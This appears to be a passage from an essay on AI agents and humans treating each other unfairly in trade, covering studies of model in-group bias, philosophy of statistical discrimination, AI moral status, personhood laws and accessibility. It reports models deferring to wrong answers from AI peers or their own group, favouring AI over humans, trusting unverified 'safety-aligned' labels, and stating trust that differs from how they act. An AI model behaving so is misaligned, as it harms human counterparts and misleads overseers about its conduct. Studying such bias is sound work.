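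A model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. These participants were scripts that gave only a letter, without reasons. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the wrong option.

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often the model adopted it |
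|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, when the tested model was of another family | 6.9% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

The rise for AI assistants was statistically significant but the small drop for humans wasn't, so the models favoured AI peers without clearly penalising humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have led the models to give weight to human input. The models may also have treated unlabelled participants as human, in which case a human label would have added nothing.

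A model that prefers AI peers could be practising statistical discrimination, since it might reasonably expect another AI to be better at science questions than an unknown person. That can't explain the result with colour groups. The researchers had assigned the model to Group Blue and told it that others were in Blue or Green, with no hint that either group was more accurate. Wrong answers from Blue still persuaded the model about four times as often as wrong answers from Green.

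In a further test, one of the seven participants gave the correct answer. This should have made the wrong answer less convincing, because fewer participants supported it and one contradicted it. But when the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other group, the models adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% with no dissenter (averaged over the three kinds of group). A correct dissenter from the model's own group made no difference. The models therefore fail the second part of the diagnostic, because evidence that should have reduced the label effect increased it.

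Suppose six AI inspectors approve a batch of chairs and a carpenter points out that the legs are loose. A purchasing agent with this habit might become more likely to accept the batch because the objection came from a human. The measured increase was smaller when the dissenter was a human than when the labels were colours or model families, and a carpenter who explained the fault would have given more than a single-letter answer.

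Asking models to explain their thinking before answering removed most of the problem. They then followed an unlabelled wrong majority only 6.7% of the time, and the majority's group no longer had a significant effect on average, although a small effect of the colours remained. Agents that reason before acting may therefore be much less prone to this problem. Soffer and colleagues warn that companies may turn reasoning off to save money, and they cite research in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority.

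Claimed credentials influenced models more than the other labels did. Models adopted the seven participants' wrong answer 19.6% of the time when the researchers described the participants as safety-aligned, compared with 6.2% when they described them as not safety-aligned. Models still favoured their own group.

Neither reaction makes much sense. Being safety-aligned has little to do with knowing which line is longer, and the credential was just an unverified sentence in the prompt that any dishonest agent could write.

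These models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the best current systems may behave differently. The smallest Llama model was so suggestible without labels (40.8%) that it distorted some averages. Every trial was a single exchange with labels supplied by the researchers, whereas a real agent has to work out over many messages who it is dealing with.

### How AI agents treat people

The majorities in that study were always wrong, so ignoring them was an advantage. To see whether agents treat people worse, researchers need a task in which people can lose something. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 AI agents into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. An agent picked one of thirteen splits, and giving one recipient more points always meant giving the other fewer.

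When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group at three different rates of exchange between one recipient's gain and the other's loss. The allocating agent faced no risk from either recipient, so caution doesn't explain the favouritism. It resembles the favouritism between Blue and Gold agents in Chen's experiments.

When the researchers said that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and the agents chose splits near the middle. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which overrides a habit picked up from human writing. This agrees with Soffer and colleagues' finding that models didn't clearly discount human majorities.

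However, the favouritism returned when agents weren't sure that their counterparts were human. Dvorak and colleagues found roughly the opposite among people, who treated a counterpart of unknown type as well as they treated a human. If real agents behave this way, a person might have to prove she is human to get fair treatment. A sole trader whose emails read like an AI's could lose out without finding out why.

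No real people took part in that experiment, and no one was paid. An agent that divides imaginary points evenly with a group called "human" might still offer a human supplier a worse contract.

Another measure of how an agent treats people is how much it relies on their advice. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, gave an agent based on GPT-4 two numerical predictions and asked it to combine them into one. They labelled the sources as human, machine learning or unknown, and showed the agent how accurate each source had been in the previous round.

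The weight an agent gives a source depends on how close its final answer is to that source's prediction. If a human predicts 100, an algorithm predicts 120 and the agent settles on 112, the human's weight is 40 out of 100. With the previous round's error held constant, the human label reduced a source's weight by about 1.5 points compared with an unknown source when both sources made large errors. The reduction was about 1.2 points when both made small errors. The machine-learning label had no significant effect.

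The penalty is very small. When the two predictions are 20 apart, a shift of 1.5 percentage points in weight moves the final answer by 0.3. The penalty could also be ordinary statistical discrimination, since the agent may have expected people to predict less accurately than algorithms, and one earlier round gives it little evidence about a particular person. A better test would give the agent fifty rounds of results and check whether the penalty disappears, as the gap between Airbnb guests disappeared once they had a review.

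Feng and colleagues also write that the agent punished human errors more severely than algorithmic ones, but their figures don't support this. Each extra unit of error reduced the weight given to the human by 0.289 points and the weight given to the algorithm by 0.301. The agent seems to have given humans slightly less weight from the start and reacted almost equally to both sources' errors.

The researchers also asked the agent how much it trusted each source. When errors were large, its answers showed no significant difference between a human and an unknown source, even though it gave the human less weight. A company checking whether a purchasing agent is fair to human suppliers should therefore look at the agent's orders rather than rely on its answers.

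Agents may also disadvantage people without seeing any label. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, with one option described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to prefer the options that a model had described. They could have been responding to quality or to a familiar style, so this isn't strictly a label effect.

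The result could still matter for a carpenter who writes her own offers. An agent might pass her over because of how she writes, even if nothing labels her a "human supplier". The matched-pair test would miss this if it changed only the label. A tester would need to send the same offer, with the same price and delivery date, once in her words and once in a model's. She could have a model rewrite her offers, which costs almost nothing but adds another step between her and the buyer.

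### What developers tell their models about other agents

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too, but allows Claude to become suspicious of an agent that turns out to be adversarial or to have bad intentions. It also asks Claude to bring the same values and judgment to AIs as to humans in the same role, while staying sensitive to relevant differences between them.

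This is mostly risk-based caution, because the suspicion depends on what the other agent does. The phrase about relevant differences allows some statistical discrimination. That seems right, since humans and AIs fail in different ways, but the document doesn't list which differences are relevant.

Both this document and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, treat what tools and subordinate agents send back as information. Soffer and colleagues point out that neither settles how much weight a model should give another agent's answer when the model disagrees with it. A purchasing agent that receives a warning from a supplier's agent therefore has to judge for itself how seriously to take it.

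It's also unclear where the preference for AI peers comes from. Companies may train their models to deal with other agents in ways they haven't published, or they may not train them for this at all. The models may have learned the preference from human writing about insiders and outsiders, or training could have strengthened it. Only the developers could find out which, and they may not have checked.

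Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to a judgment before it sees what its peers think. The furniture seller could likewise have its agent estimate a buyer's risk from the payment record and the bank letter before it learns whether the buyer is an AI. If the agent then changes its estimate, the seller can see how much the label affected it and check whether any data on defaults justify the change.

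## Whether accurate suspicion can be unfair

Suppose the furniture seller has nothing against AI agents and has correctly measured default rates of 10% for first-time human buyers and 31% for first-time AI buyers. It could ask every unknown buyer for a $400 deposit, ask only AI buyers for one, or refuse AI buyers. Of every hundred AI buyers, 69 would have paid, and the people behind those orders may feel that the seller is holding them responsible for the other 31.

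Philosophers have several arguments that such a complaint can be fair even when the figures are right. They mostly had human targets in mind, so some of their arguments may not work for software. The arguments also apply when an AI is suspicious of humans. An AI purchasing agent might have equally accurate figures showing that 31% of unknown human suppliers fail to deliver, compared with 10% of AI suppliers, and hold this against a carpenter who would have delivered on time.

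### The demand to be judged as an individual

In 1965, managers at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter, told staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff stopped serving anyone who looked gay. More than 150 people joined a sit-in. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) discusses a protest leaflet that appealed to "the worth of an individual" and how that individual behaved. Beeghly points out that the leaflet's complaint would stand even if the young gay customers had been rowdier than average.

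Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, develops this complaint into an argument:

1. What makes people individuals, in the sense that matters morally, is that they are autonomous. They have wills of their own and partly shape their own lives.
2. Respecting someone as autonomous means giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices by which she has shaped her life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
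3. Anyone who judges her only by her category, when such evidence is available, gives it no weight.

A seller can therefore fail to respect a buyer even if everything it believes about her category is true.

Eidelson's claim that people shape their own lives requires only that they can reflect on their goals and change them. He accepts that upbringing and social pressure also shape their lives a great deal. In his view, what makes someone an individual is having her own will, not being physically separate from others. Conjoined twins are therefore two individuals despite sharing a body, and nobody owes a rock individual treatment just because it is separate from other rocks.

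The legal scholar Frederick Schauer objects that evidence about an individual relies on generalisations too, much as Aigner and Cain suggested about test scores. He writes that what looks like individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes" (quoted in Liu and Liang 2020, *What It Means to Respect Individuality*). Schauer is right about evidence, but Eidelson objects only to leaving out a person's choices, not to using statistics. If a buyer has paid forty invoices on time, the seller needs a generalisation to predict that she will pay the next one, but that generalisation is about something she chose to do.

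But the words "reasonably available" leave a gap. Beeghly imagines a bigot who passes the Dewey's protesters on a bus and thinks vile things about them. He has no chance to learn about them individually, so he ignores no available evidence, yet he has clearly done something wrong. Eidelson can reply that there are other ways to wrong people, and he doesn't claim that all wrongful discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. Still, the same gap limits how far his argument protects an unverified buyer, who has no record for the seller to ignore.

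Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a simpler rule, that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available. Beeghly replies that a woman who ignores information about a cup in her cupboard doesn't wrong the cup, so the rule needs a reason why we owe this to people. Autonomy could be that reason, but on that argument we owe this to an AI agent for its own sake only if the agent has a will of its own.

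Eidelson applies the argument even where there is no history of oppression, as when an employer rejects a job applicant for an old conviction despite obvious evidence that he has reformed. But the argument does assume that the person being judged controls her own conduct. Eidelson adds that predictions about people should leave room for them to choose otherwise. The AI purchasing agent may expect the carpenter to deliver late, but it shouldn't assume that humans can't help being late. Assuming that a model can't help its habits is less insulting and may be correct.

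A dental practice that has always paid its bills can make this argument on its own behalf, whatever software it orders with. If the seller has the practice's payment history and refuses the practice's AI agent anyway, the seller is ignoring the practice's own choices. The argument doesn't rule out requiring a deposit from a buyer with no payment history, even if the seller asks only AI buyers for one.

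### Gatecrashers, taxis and buses

Legal philosophers discuss a puzzle about statistical evidence in which a thousand people watch a rodeo, but the organiser has sold only 499 tickets and nobody can tell who paid. Any given spectator has a 50.1% chance of being a gatecrasher. In a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not, so the organiser could apparently sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

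Most people find this unfair, and a higher probability doesn't remove the discomfort. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines two men who independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five. A single pellet kills the victim. There is a 95% chance that it came from the first man's gun, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong.

The puzzle suggests an argument against refusing AI buyers:

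1. Holding something against someone requires evidence about that individual, not just about how often others do it.
2. A category's default rate shows only how often others default.
3. Refusing a buyer because of that rate holds default against the buyer.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases about a bus that causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness's evidence but typically not the market share. The obvious objection to treating them differently is that both kinds of evidence would be wrong equally often.

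Thomson answers that individualised evidence is causally connected to the fact in question. Suppose six out of ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab and a taxi causes an accident. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to her. Red Cab's market share has no such connection to the accident. Thomson thinks that anyone who invites others to rely on a claim needs a kind of guarantee, so that being right isn't just luck, and must be surer of having one when a mistake would do those people more harm.

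Enoch and colleagues rely on the idea of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who believes her lottery ticket has lost because of the odds would believe this even if it had won, so her belief is insensitive. It would be sensitive if she had checked the winning numbers in a newspaper, because she probably wouldn't then believe that a winning ticket had lost. A seller's belief that an AI buyer will default is insensitive if it rests only on the label, because the seller would believe the same of an AI buyer that was going to pay. A belief that the buyer can pay, based on a bank's confirmation, is sensitive if the bank would have refused to confirm this for an empty account.

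Neither explanation is secure. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* offers counterexamples to both. Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They defend the law's suspicion of statistical evidence by its effect on incentives. If a court will hold a spectator liable whether or not she pays, she has less reason to buy a ticket. Similarly, if every shop will refuse an operator's agent however it behaves, the operator has less reason to make it behave well.

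Some statistics are evidence about the individual, though. Thomson imagines that a red taxi hits a parked car four blocks beyond the accident and that its driver seems drunk. His drunkenness would explain both crashes. Similarly, a fault in the weights that copies of a model share could explain both one copy's mistaken order and another's. The record of an exact version can therefore be individualised evidence in Thomson's sense, but the default rate for all AI buyers usually isn't, because they use many models and have different principals.

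The defendants in several of these puzzles are taxi and bus companies, so the argument doesn't depend on a human target or a history of oppression. *Freedom and Generalisation* (2017) offers another explanation of the puzzle. It argues that some generalisations presuppose that a cause made someone's behaviour unfree, while a criminal trial presupposes that she was free. That explanation could help a carpenter accused of fraud, but it would help a program only if the program were free in the same sense.

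### Believing the worst and guarding against it

The main weakness of the argument from the gatecrasher case is that refusing credit differs from finding someone guilty. Enoch and colleagues say that statistics can justify avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a poor record. A customer can avoid them without believing that today's sandwich is bad. Similarly, at a default rate of 31%, the seller shouldn't believe that an AI buyer will default, because the buyer probably won't, but the seller can still see that it would lose money on the average order.

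Blame requires more than statistical evidence. In *Statistical resentment*, Enoch and Spectre (2021) discuss a woman who knows that 95% of her co-workers badmouth each other. That figure can never make it appropriate for her to resent a particular colleague, though a reliable friend's testimony could.

The seller's 31% can therefore justify a deposit but not an accusation. The seller would go beyond its evidence if it put the buyer on a fraud list that other shops use, or told a customer that her agent was dishonest. An AI purchasing agent would do the same if it described the carpenter as unreliable in a file for other agents. If the buyer pays in full, the seller can deduct the deposit from the bill and has nothing to retract, but it would owe a correction if it had called the buyer a fraudster.

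A precaution can be unjustified even when it implies no blame. If every shop refuses a buyer credit, she has to go without it, even if none of them thinks she is a cheat. The harm to her can outweigh the risk the precaution prevents.

### Moral stakes and the evidence a belief needs

According to the view called moral encroachment, a belief needs more evidence to be justified if the belief might wrong someone. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives the example of believing that Jones is a janitor because most Salvadoreans at the school are janitors. Another philosopher, Rima Basu, discusses Spencer, who predicts from apparently good evidence that a black diner will tip badly. The argument is:

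1. How much evidence a belief needs depends on what a mistake would cost.
2. Those costs include moral costs to the person the belief is about.
3. Wrongly believing someone dishonest because of her category has a high moral cost.

The same probability could then justify a belief about tomorrow's weather but not the belief that this buyer is a cheat.

An everyday example supports the idea that it matters how much harm a mistake would do. Thomson would tell someone that there is cold chicken in the icebox because she put it there that morning. But if a mistake would cause that person a terrible loss, she thinks she should get up and look. Her example is about what one may tell others, though, and a critic can say that the evidence for the chicken is the same in both cases. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, criticises moral encroachment on behalf of evidentialism, which holds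 that only evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. She argues that every morally wrong belief involves some error in how the believer gathered or interpreted the evidence. Spencer, for example, may have overlooked something about this diner. Defenders of encroachment can reply by describing a more careful Spencer, and the dispute is then about whether such a person is possible.

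Moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect whether it is justified, doesn't always protect the person judged. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers racial generalisations for which high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify. Defenders of moral encroachment can accept this result, but it makes the view a less dependable defence against stereotyping.

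Basu also holds that a belief can itself wrong someone. Enoch and Spectre reject this in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, noting that someone who commits a fallacy typically wrongs nobody and owes nobody an apology. Their objection doesn't refute Bolinger, because the moral harm of acting on a false belief could raise the standard of evidence even if the belief alone wronged no one.

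The seller can ask for a deposit without wrongly believing that a buyer is dishonest, because it only needs the 31% estimate. Sarah Moss argues that encroachment should also cover degrees of confidence, which could make the estimate harder to justify. But the seller must still decide whether to ship the chairs, and ignoring the figure would put the risk on the seller.

Bolinger also has a more practical worry, that relying on demographic generalisations exposes members of the same group to a greater risk of mistakes than other people. If ten shops refuse all AI buyers, an honest firm that uses one loses all ten orders. If each shop instead used its own check and independently refused 10% of honest buyers by mistake, the chance that all ten would refuse that firm would be one in ten billion. The errors of real checks overlap more than that, but shops that rely on the same label all make the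 same error.

The argument applies only if a mistake would harm someone in a way that matters morally. She doesn't have to control the trait others judge her by, or have a history of oppression, though such a history can make the harm worse. The argument therefore protects the carpenter, who could lose her livelihood. It also protects an AI buyer, but mainly because refusing to deal with the AI harms its principal.

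### Demeaning treatment

Hellman has argued that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them. An argument on these lines runs:

1. It is wrong to treat someone as having lower moral worth than others.
2. Whether treatment does this depends on its social meaning, including the history behind it, and not only on what anyone intends.
3. Worse treatment by category can have this meaning even if the base rate is right.

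Many people would think that a shop wronged its customers if it secretly ranked them by race, though one might say that treating someone as inferior does no harm if nobody finds out.

Eidelson thinks that social meaning matters only because of its effects. Spitting in someone's direction is an insult because of a convention, and if a useful practice is insulting only by convention, changing the convention may be better than giving up the practice. Someone the practice insults today can reply that conventions change slowly. Eidelson agrees that disregarding the predictable harm of an apparent insult is itself disrespectful.

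Using accurate group averages often doesn't demean anyone, as when car insurers charge young drivers more. This is consistent with the argument, since young drivers don't have a long history of being treated as inferior. Lennie (2025) objects instead that accounts of demeaning treatment don't fully acknowledge how people's social environment affects their autonomy. On this view, the options a refused buyer loses may matter as much as what the refusal expresses.

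The argument applies only if the target has moral worth that the treatment could deny, and usually only if a history gives the treatment its meaning. The target doesn't have to control its own conduct. Requiring a deposit from AI agents has no such history and is hard to see as demeaning. Banning them could still demean a blind customer who relies on one, especially if the shop said it wanted only "real" customers. If an AI purchasing agent refused human suppliers, there would be no history of machines oppressing people to give the refusal meaning either. But if the suppliers without AI were mostly old or poor, the refusal could easily take on the meaning of older insults to those groups.

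### Compounded injustice

A default rate can be accurate because of an earlier injustice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* describes Hellman's example of a woman whom a lender refuses because of her low income. Her income is low because she is a woman and is paid less as a result, so the refusal adds to the injustice though the lender never considers her sex. Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, calls the reason against doing this the Anti-compounding Injustice Principle. The argument is:

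1. The fact that an action would compound an earlier injustice is a reason against it.
2. One compounds an injustice by using its results as a reason to disadvantage its victims further.
3. Some accurate base rates are results of injustice.

More accurate data can't solve this problem, because the data are already right.

A lender might ask why it should pay for something that employers did. Hellman's principle gives it only a reason to do so, which a large enough expected loss can outweigh, but the lender should at least consider milder terms. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that some of the principle's appeal comes from a separate duty he calls the proportionality duty.

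The definition also depends on the lender's reasons. A lender that refused the same woman by tossing a coin would not have compounded any injustice, though she would be no better off. Hellman could answer that compounding is only one way to wrong a borrower. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, identifies several problems with the duty and suggests amendments.

A seller can rarely tell how much of a default rate comes from injustice, but it may still know enough to prefer precautions that poorer buyers can afford. Even a $400 deposit required of every buyer could compound an injustice if some honest buyers can't raise the money because their employers underpaid them.

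This argument applies only to someone who has suffered an earlier injustice, whether or not she controls her conduct. A model released last month has no such history. If earlier refusals made AI-run firms less reliable, using their default rate would compound an injustice only if those refusals were unjust and not merely mistaken. A human supplier can more easily have suffered an earlier injustice. The carpenter may deliver late because banks unfairly refused her a loan for a van, and a purchasing agent that marks her down for late deliveries would add to that injustice.

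### Harm and the three policies

Beeghly notes that Lippert-Rasmussen has a harm-focused theory of wrongful discrimination and doesn't think it inherently wrong to fail to treat people as individuals. Applied to refusing AI buyers, an argument from harm would be:

1. Discrimination is wrong, when it is, because it leaves people worse off.
2. Refusing honest buyers leaves them worse off.
3. The seller could protect itself in a way that costs them less.

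The bigot on the bus is a problem for this theory because his thoughts leave nobody worse off. A defender could say that the bigot has a bad attitude but doesn't discriminate against anyone until he acts on it.

The harm of a refusal depends on the buyer's alternatives. The buyer may lose only a few minutes if the shop next door accepts AI orders, but the harm is much greater if every shop refuses. A seller that knows most of its competitors refuse AI agents therefore has a stronger reason not to refuse them.

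The seller can use arithmetic to help determine whether it has a milder way to protect itself. Suppose a hundred first-time human buyers and a hundred first-time AI buyers each order $1,000 worth of chairs. Paying a $400 deposit one month early costs an honest buyer about $4 in interest at 12% a year. A refusal costs an honest buyer $50 in lost time and a higher price elsewhere. No buyer who can pay a deposit goes to another shop.

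| Policy | Seller's profit | Cost to the 69 reliable AI buyers | Cost to the 90 reliable human buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit from every unknown buyer | $15,400 | $276 | $360 |
| Deposit from AI buyers only | $11,400 | $276 | $0 |
| Refusal of AI buyers | $10,000 | $3,450 | $0 |

In this example, refusing AI buyers is the worst policy for both the seller and honest AI buyers. But this depends on buyers accepting the deposit. If seven of the 69 reliable AI buyers went elsewhere rather than pay the deposit, the seller would make nothing from AI orders and could refuse them at no loss. It would then have to decide whether serving the other 62 for no profit was worth the trouble. If 20 of the 90 reliable human buyers left, the seller would gain nothing by asking humans for a deposit.

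Requiring a deposit from everyone treats both labels alike and is the easiest policy to defend, as long as the seller has another option for honest buyers who can't raise the money. Requiring one only from AI buyers is also defensible if the seller waives it for a buyer with good evidence, because the deposit costs little, requiring it doesn't imply that anyone has done wrong, and the difference in default rates is real. Outright refusal is much harder to justify when a deposit would work, and harder still if the seller won't look at the principal's payment history.

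The harm argument applies to any target that can be made worse off, even one with no history of oppression and no control over its conduct. It covers the principal behind an AI buyer, whether or not the AI itself can be harmed. It also covers the carpenter, and because she is a person, the arguments from individuality and demeaning treatment can apply directly to her too. So when failure rates are identical, a purchasing agent needs a better reason to refuse her outright than a shop needs to refuse a program. The purchasing agent could protect itself by paying her when the tables arrive, perhaps with an advance for the wood.

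## Who is wronged by unjustified refusal

Suppose the furniture seller refuses an order from the dental practice's AI agent, though a deposit would have protected the seller just as well. The practice may have a complaint, and so may Larkspur, the company that runs the agent, and perhaps the agent itself. A carpenter has a similar complaint if an AI purchasing agent turns her down for being human. How much such a refusal matters can vary widely among them, from hardly at all to a serious wrong.

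### Whether the AI itself has a complaint

A refusal can wrong the AI only if the AI has moral status. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) uses the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition, under which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that, for its own sake, others may not do certain things to it. A rock has no moral status, so crushing it does not wrong it. The paper links moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, and to sapience, which includes self-awareness and acting on reasons.

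They then propose the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, where "substrate" means the material a mind runs on. It holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have identical conscious experiences and "differ only in the substrate of their implementation". They argue that rejecting the principle would resemble racism, because the difference between silicon and carbon matters no more morally than a difference in skin colour. A companion principle covers beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so an AI wouldn't count for less because engineers designed it.

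The furniture seller could accept both principles and still ask AI buyers for a deposit because 31% of them default. It also asks some of its human customers for deposits, even though they all have the same moral status. But it could not then dismiss an AI's suffering, if the AI can suffer, on the grounds that the suffering happens in a computer.

The principle also applies only to beings that are alike in function and experience. Nobody knows whether a shopping agent experiences anything, and it functions differently from a person, since it can run as a thousand copies. The principle therefore leaves open whether the agent has equal status, lower status or none. If two beings did function identically, they would presumably default equally often, so the seller would have no risk-based reason to treat them differently.

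Bostrom and Yudkowsky reported wide agreement that the AI systems of the time had no moral status. There is less agreement now. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have moral status in the near future, because they are conscious or "robustly agentic", which roughly means able to plan and pursue goals. Each argument combines a moral claim, that the property is enough for moral status, with a factual claim, that some near-future systems will have it. For consciousness, the factual claim depends on the view that certain computational features, such as a "global workspace" that shares information across the whole system, are enough to produce it. Long and colleagues consider neither argument certain, but likely enough to be right that AI companies should start taking proportionate precautions.

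The computer scientist Joanna Bryson took the opposite view in a 2010 essay, *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argued that people design, own and operate robots and remain fully responsible for them, and that treating robots as persons diverts care and responsibility from human beings. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence of conscious AI and that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because users would start to demand rights for them. These are good reasons to be careful about what companies build, but they don't show that an existing system has no experiences.

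*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, but argues that current neural networks are unlikely to have it because of their architecture. It also argues that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the way frontier systems work in swarms makes this problem worse.

The dispute matters less for refusing an AI's order than for deleting an AI. If the agent is conscious, the refusal harms it only if being refused feels bad. If it has goals, the refusal frustrates one of them only until it tries another shop. So even someone who finds Long and colleagues persuasive should think the agent's own complaint is weak. Telling the agent why the shop refused might be a proportionate precaution, and it would also help the customer.

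### Laws that deny AI personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Companies are legal persons, but several American states have denied AI that status. Idaho's 2022 statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not change the status of existing corporations and towns. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and that Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022.

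Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma representative who filed a bill to prohibit AI personhood, told a reporter that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*). He also gave a practical reason, warning that a company could blame the AI when its self-driving car crashed (Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

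The worry about liability is reasonable. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents Claudio Zucca's argument that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them and give each very little money. If one with $1,000 caused $50,000 of damage, the victim might recover only the $1,000.

Some of the bills go further and declare what AI is. Ohio's would call AI systems "nonsentient", according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* objects that legislators can't resolve a scientific and philosophical question, and considers such declarations especially unwise. The Regulatory Review similarly objects that these laws leave no way to reopen the question if the evidence changes.

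Personhood laws make little difference to the furniture seller. An AI can't sue over a refused order, but legal personhood wouldn't entitle it to buy chairs either, since a shop can generally turn down an order from a company, which is a legal person. The law can also protect beings that aren't legal persons. Animals can't sue in their own names, but the law still punishes people for cruelty to them. Personhood laws also don't take any rights away from the dental practice.

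### Whether refusing an agent refuses its user

The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity somewhat supports Meta's claim that blocking an agent also blocks its user. The judges described Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

But treating the assistant as a tool can also hurt the user, because it makes her the one who breaks the site's rules. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The judges rejected Amazon's reading of the hacking law partly because they worried it could make ordinary users criminals.

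At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key to Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. On that view, Amazon can stop Perplexity without shutting out the user, just as a landlord can stop a stranger carrying a tenant's key without locking out the tenant. The analogy may fit Muse better than Comet, because Muse doesn't run on the shopper's own machine, but the shopper's loss is the same wherever the software runs.

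How much a customer loses when a shop refuses her AI agent depends on her alternatives. A restaurant that bans dogs doesn't turn away most dog owners, because they can leave the dog at home. Similarly, most of a shop's customers can fill in the order form themselves.

Customers whose shopping agents are refused may lose the chance to compare prices. In a brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organisations pointed out that Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, couldn't compare products across sites. They cited an estimate that obstacles to airfare comparison cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. Nobody has shown that bans on shopping agents have a similar effect, but the airfare estimate suggests that small losses for each customer can add up.

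Amazon has losses too. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the company argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent advertising views before it charges advertisers. That is a reason to make agents identify themselves, which would make the filtering easier.

### When an agent is the practical way in

The restaurant's ban on dogs does exclude a blind customer who needs her guide dog. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), businesses open to the public must make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers, unless a change would fundamentally alter what they offer. Restaurants must therefore generally admit guide dogs. A blind customer could argue that a shop with a "no agents" rule owes her the same exception for her AI agent.

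She may have good reason to need one. Blind people often use a screen reader, which turns a page's text and code into speech or braille. Taylor (2025), in *AI will be a Big Win for Blind Users*, explains that traditional screen readers rely entirely on the code and can't interpret the visual layout when the code is poor, but newer AI tools can help them do so. Poor code is common. A 2026 study cited in Tech Policy Press' *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* found accessibility flaws on more than 95% of the top million web pages.

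Suppose a sighted customer needs ten minutes to order chairs by hand, while a blind customer using a screen reader needs ninety minutes per attempt. One in three of her attempts fails at the last step, so an order takes her 135 minutes on average. With an agent, either customer can order in two minutes. A ban on agents therefore adds eight minutes to the sighted customer's order and more than two hours to the blind customer's.

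The shop might reply that she can still come in person or use another channel. This is a good reply if the alternative works. A phone line with the same prices, short waits and staff who can take the order would remove most of her complaint, though a deaf and blind customer might need something else. Fixing the website would also remove most of it, and the agent would then be only a convenience.

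Recent disputes suggest that the other channels often work badly. A resolution by the American Council of the Blind (2026) about Amazon's Disability Access Line asked the company to offer several accessible ways to verify an account and to agree on measurable standards of service. Tests meant to keep out software can also be an obstacle. The Luxembourg government's *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025) reports that screen-reader users surveyed in 2024 still ranked CAPTCHAs, the puzzles visitors solve to show they are human, as the web's worst accessibility problem.

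hCaptcha, one supplier of these puzzles, offers blind users a cookie, a small browser file that is supposed to let them skip the puzzle. In July, the National Federation of the Blind (2026) condemned the cookie. Users have to register an email address and may have to send codes by text message. The cookie then expires, and browser privacy settings often block it without warning. hCaptcha also describes a text-based challenge for people who can't do the visual one. The Federation wants sites to use checks that run invisibly and require no action from the visitor.

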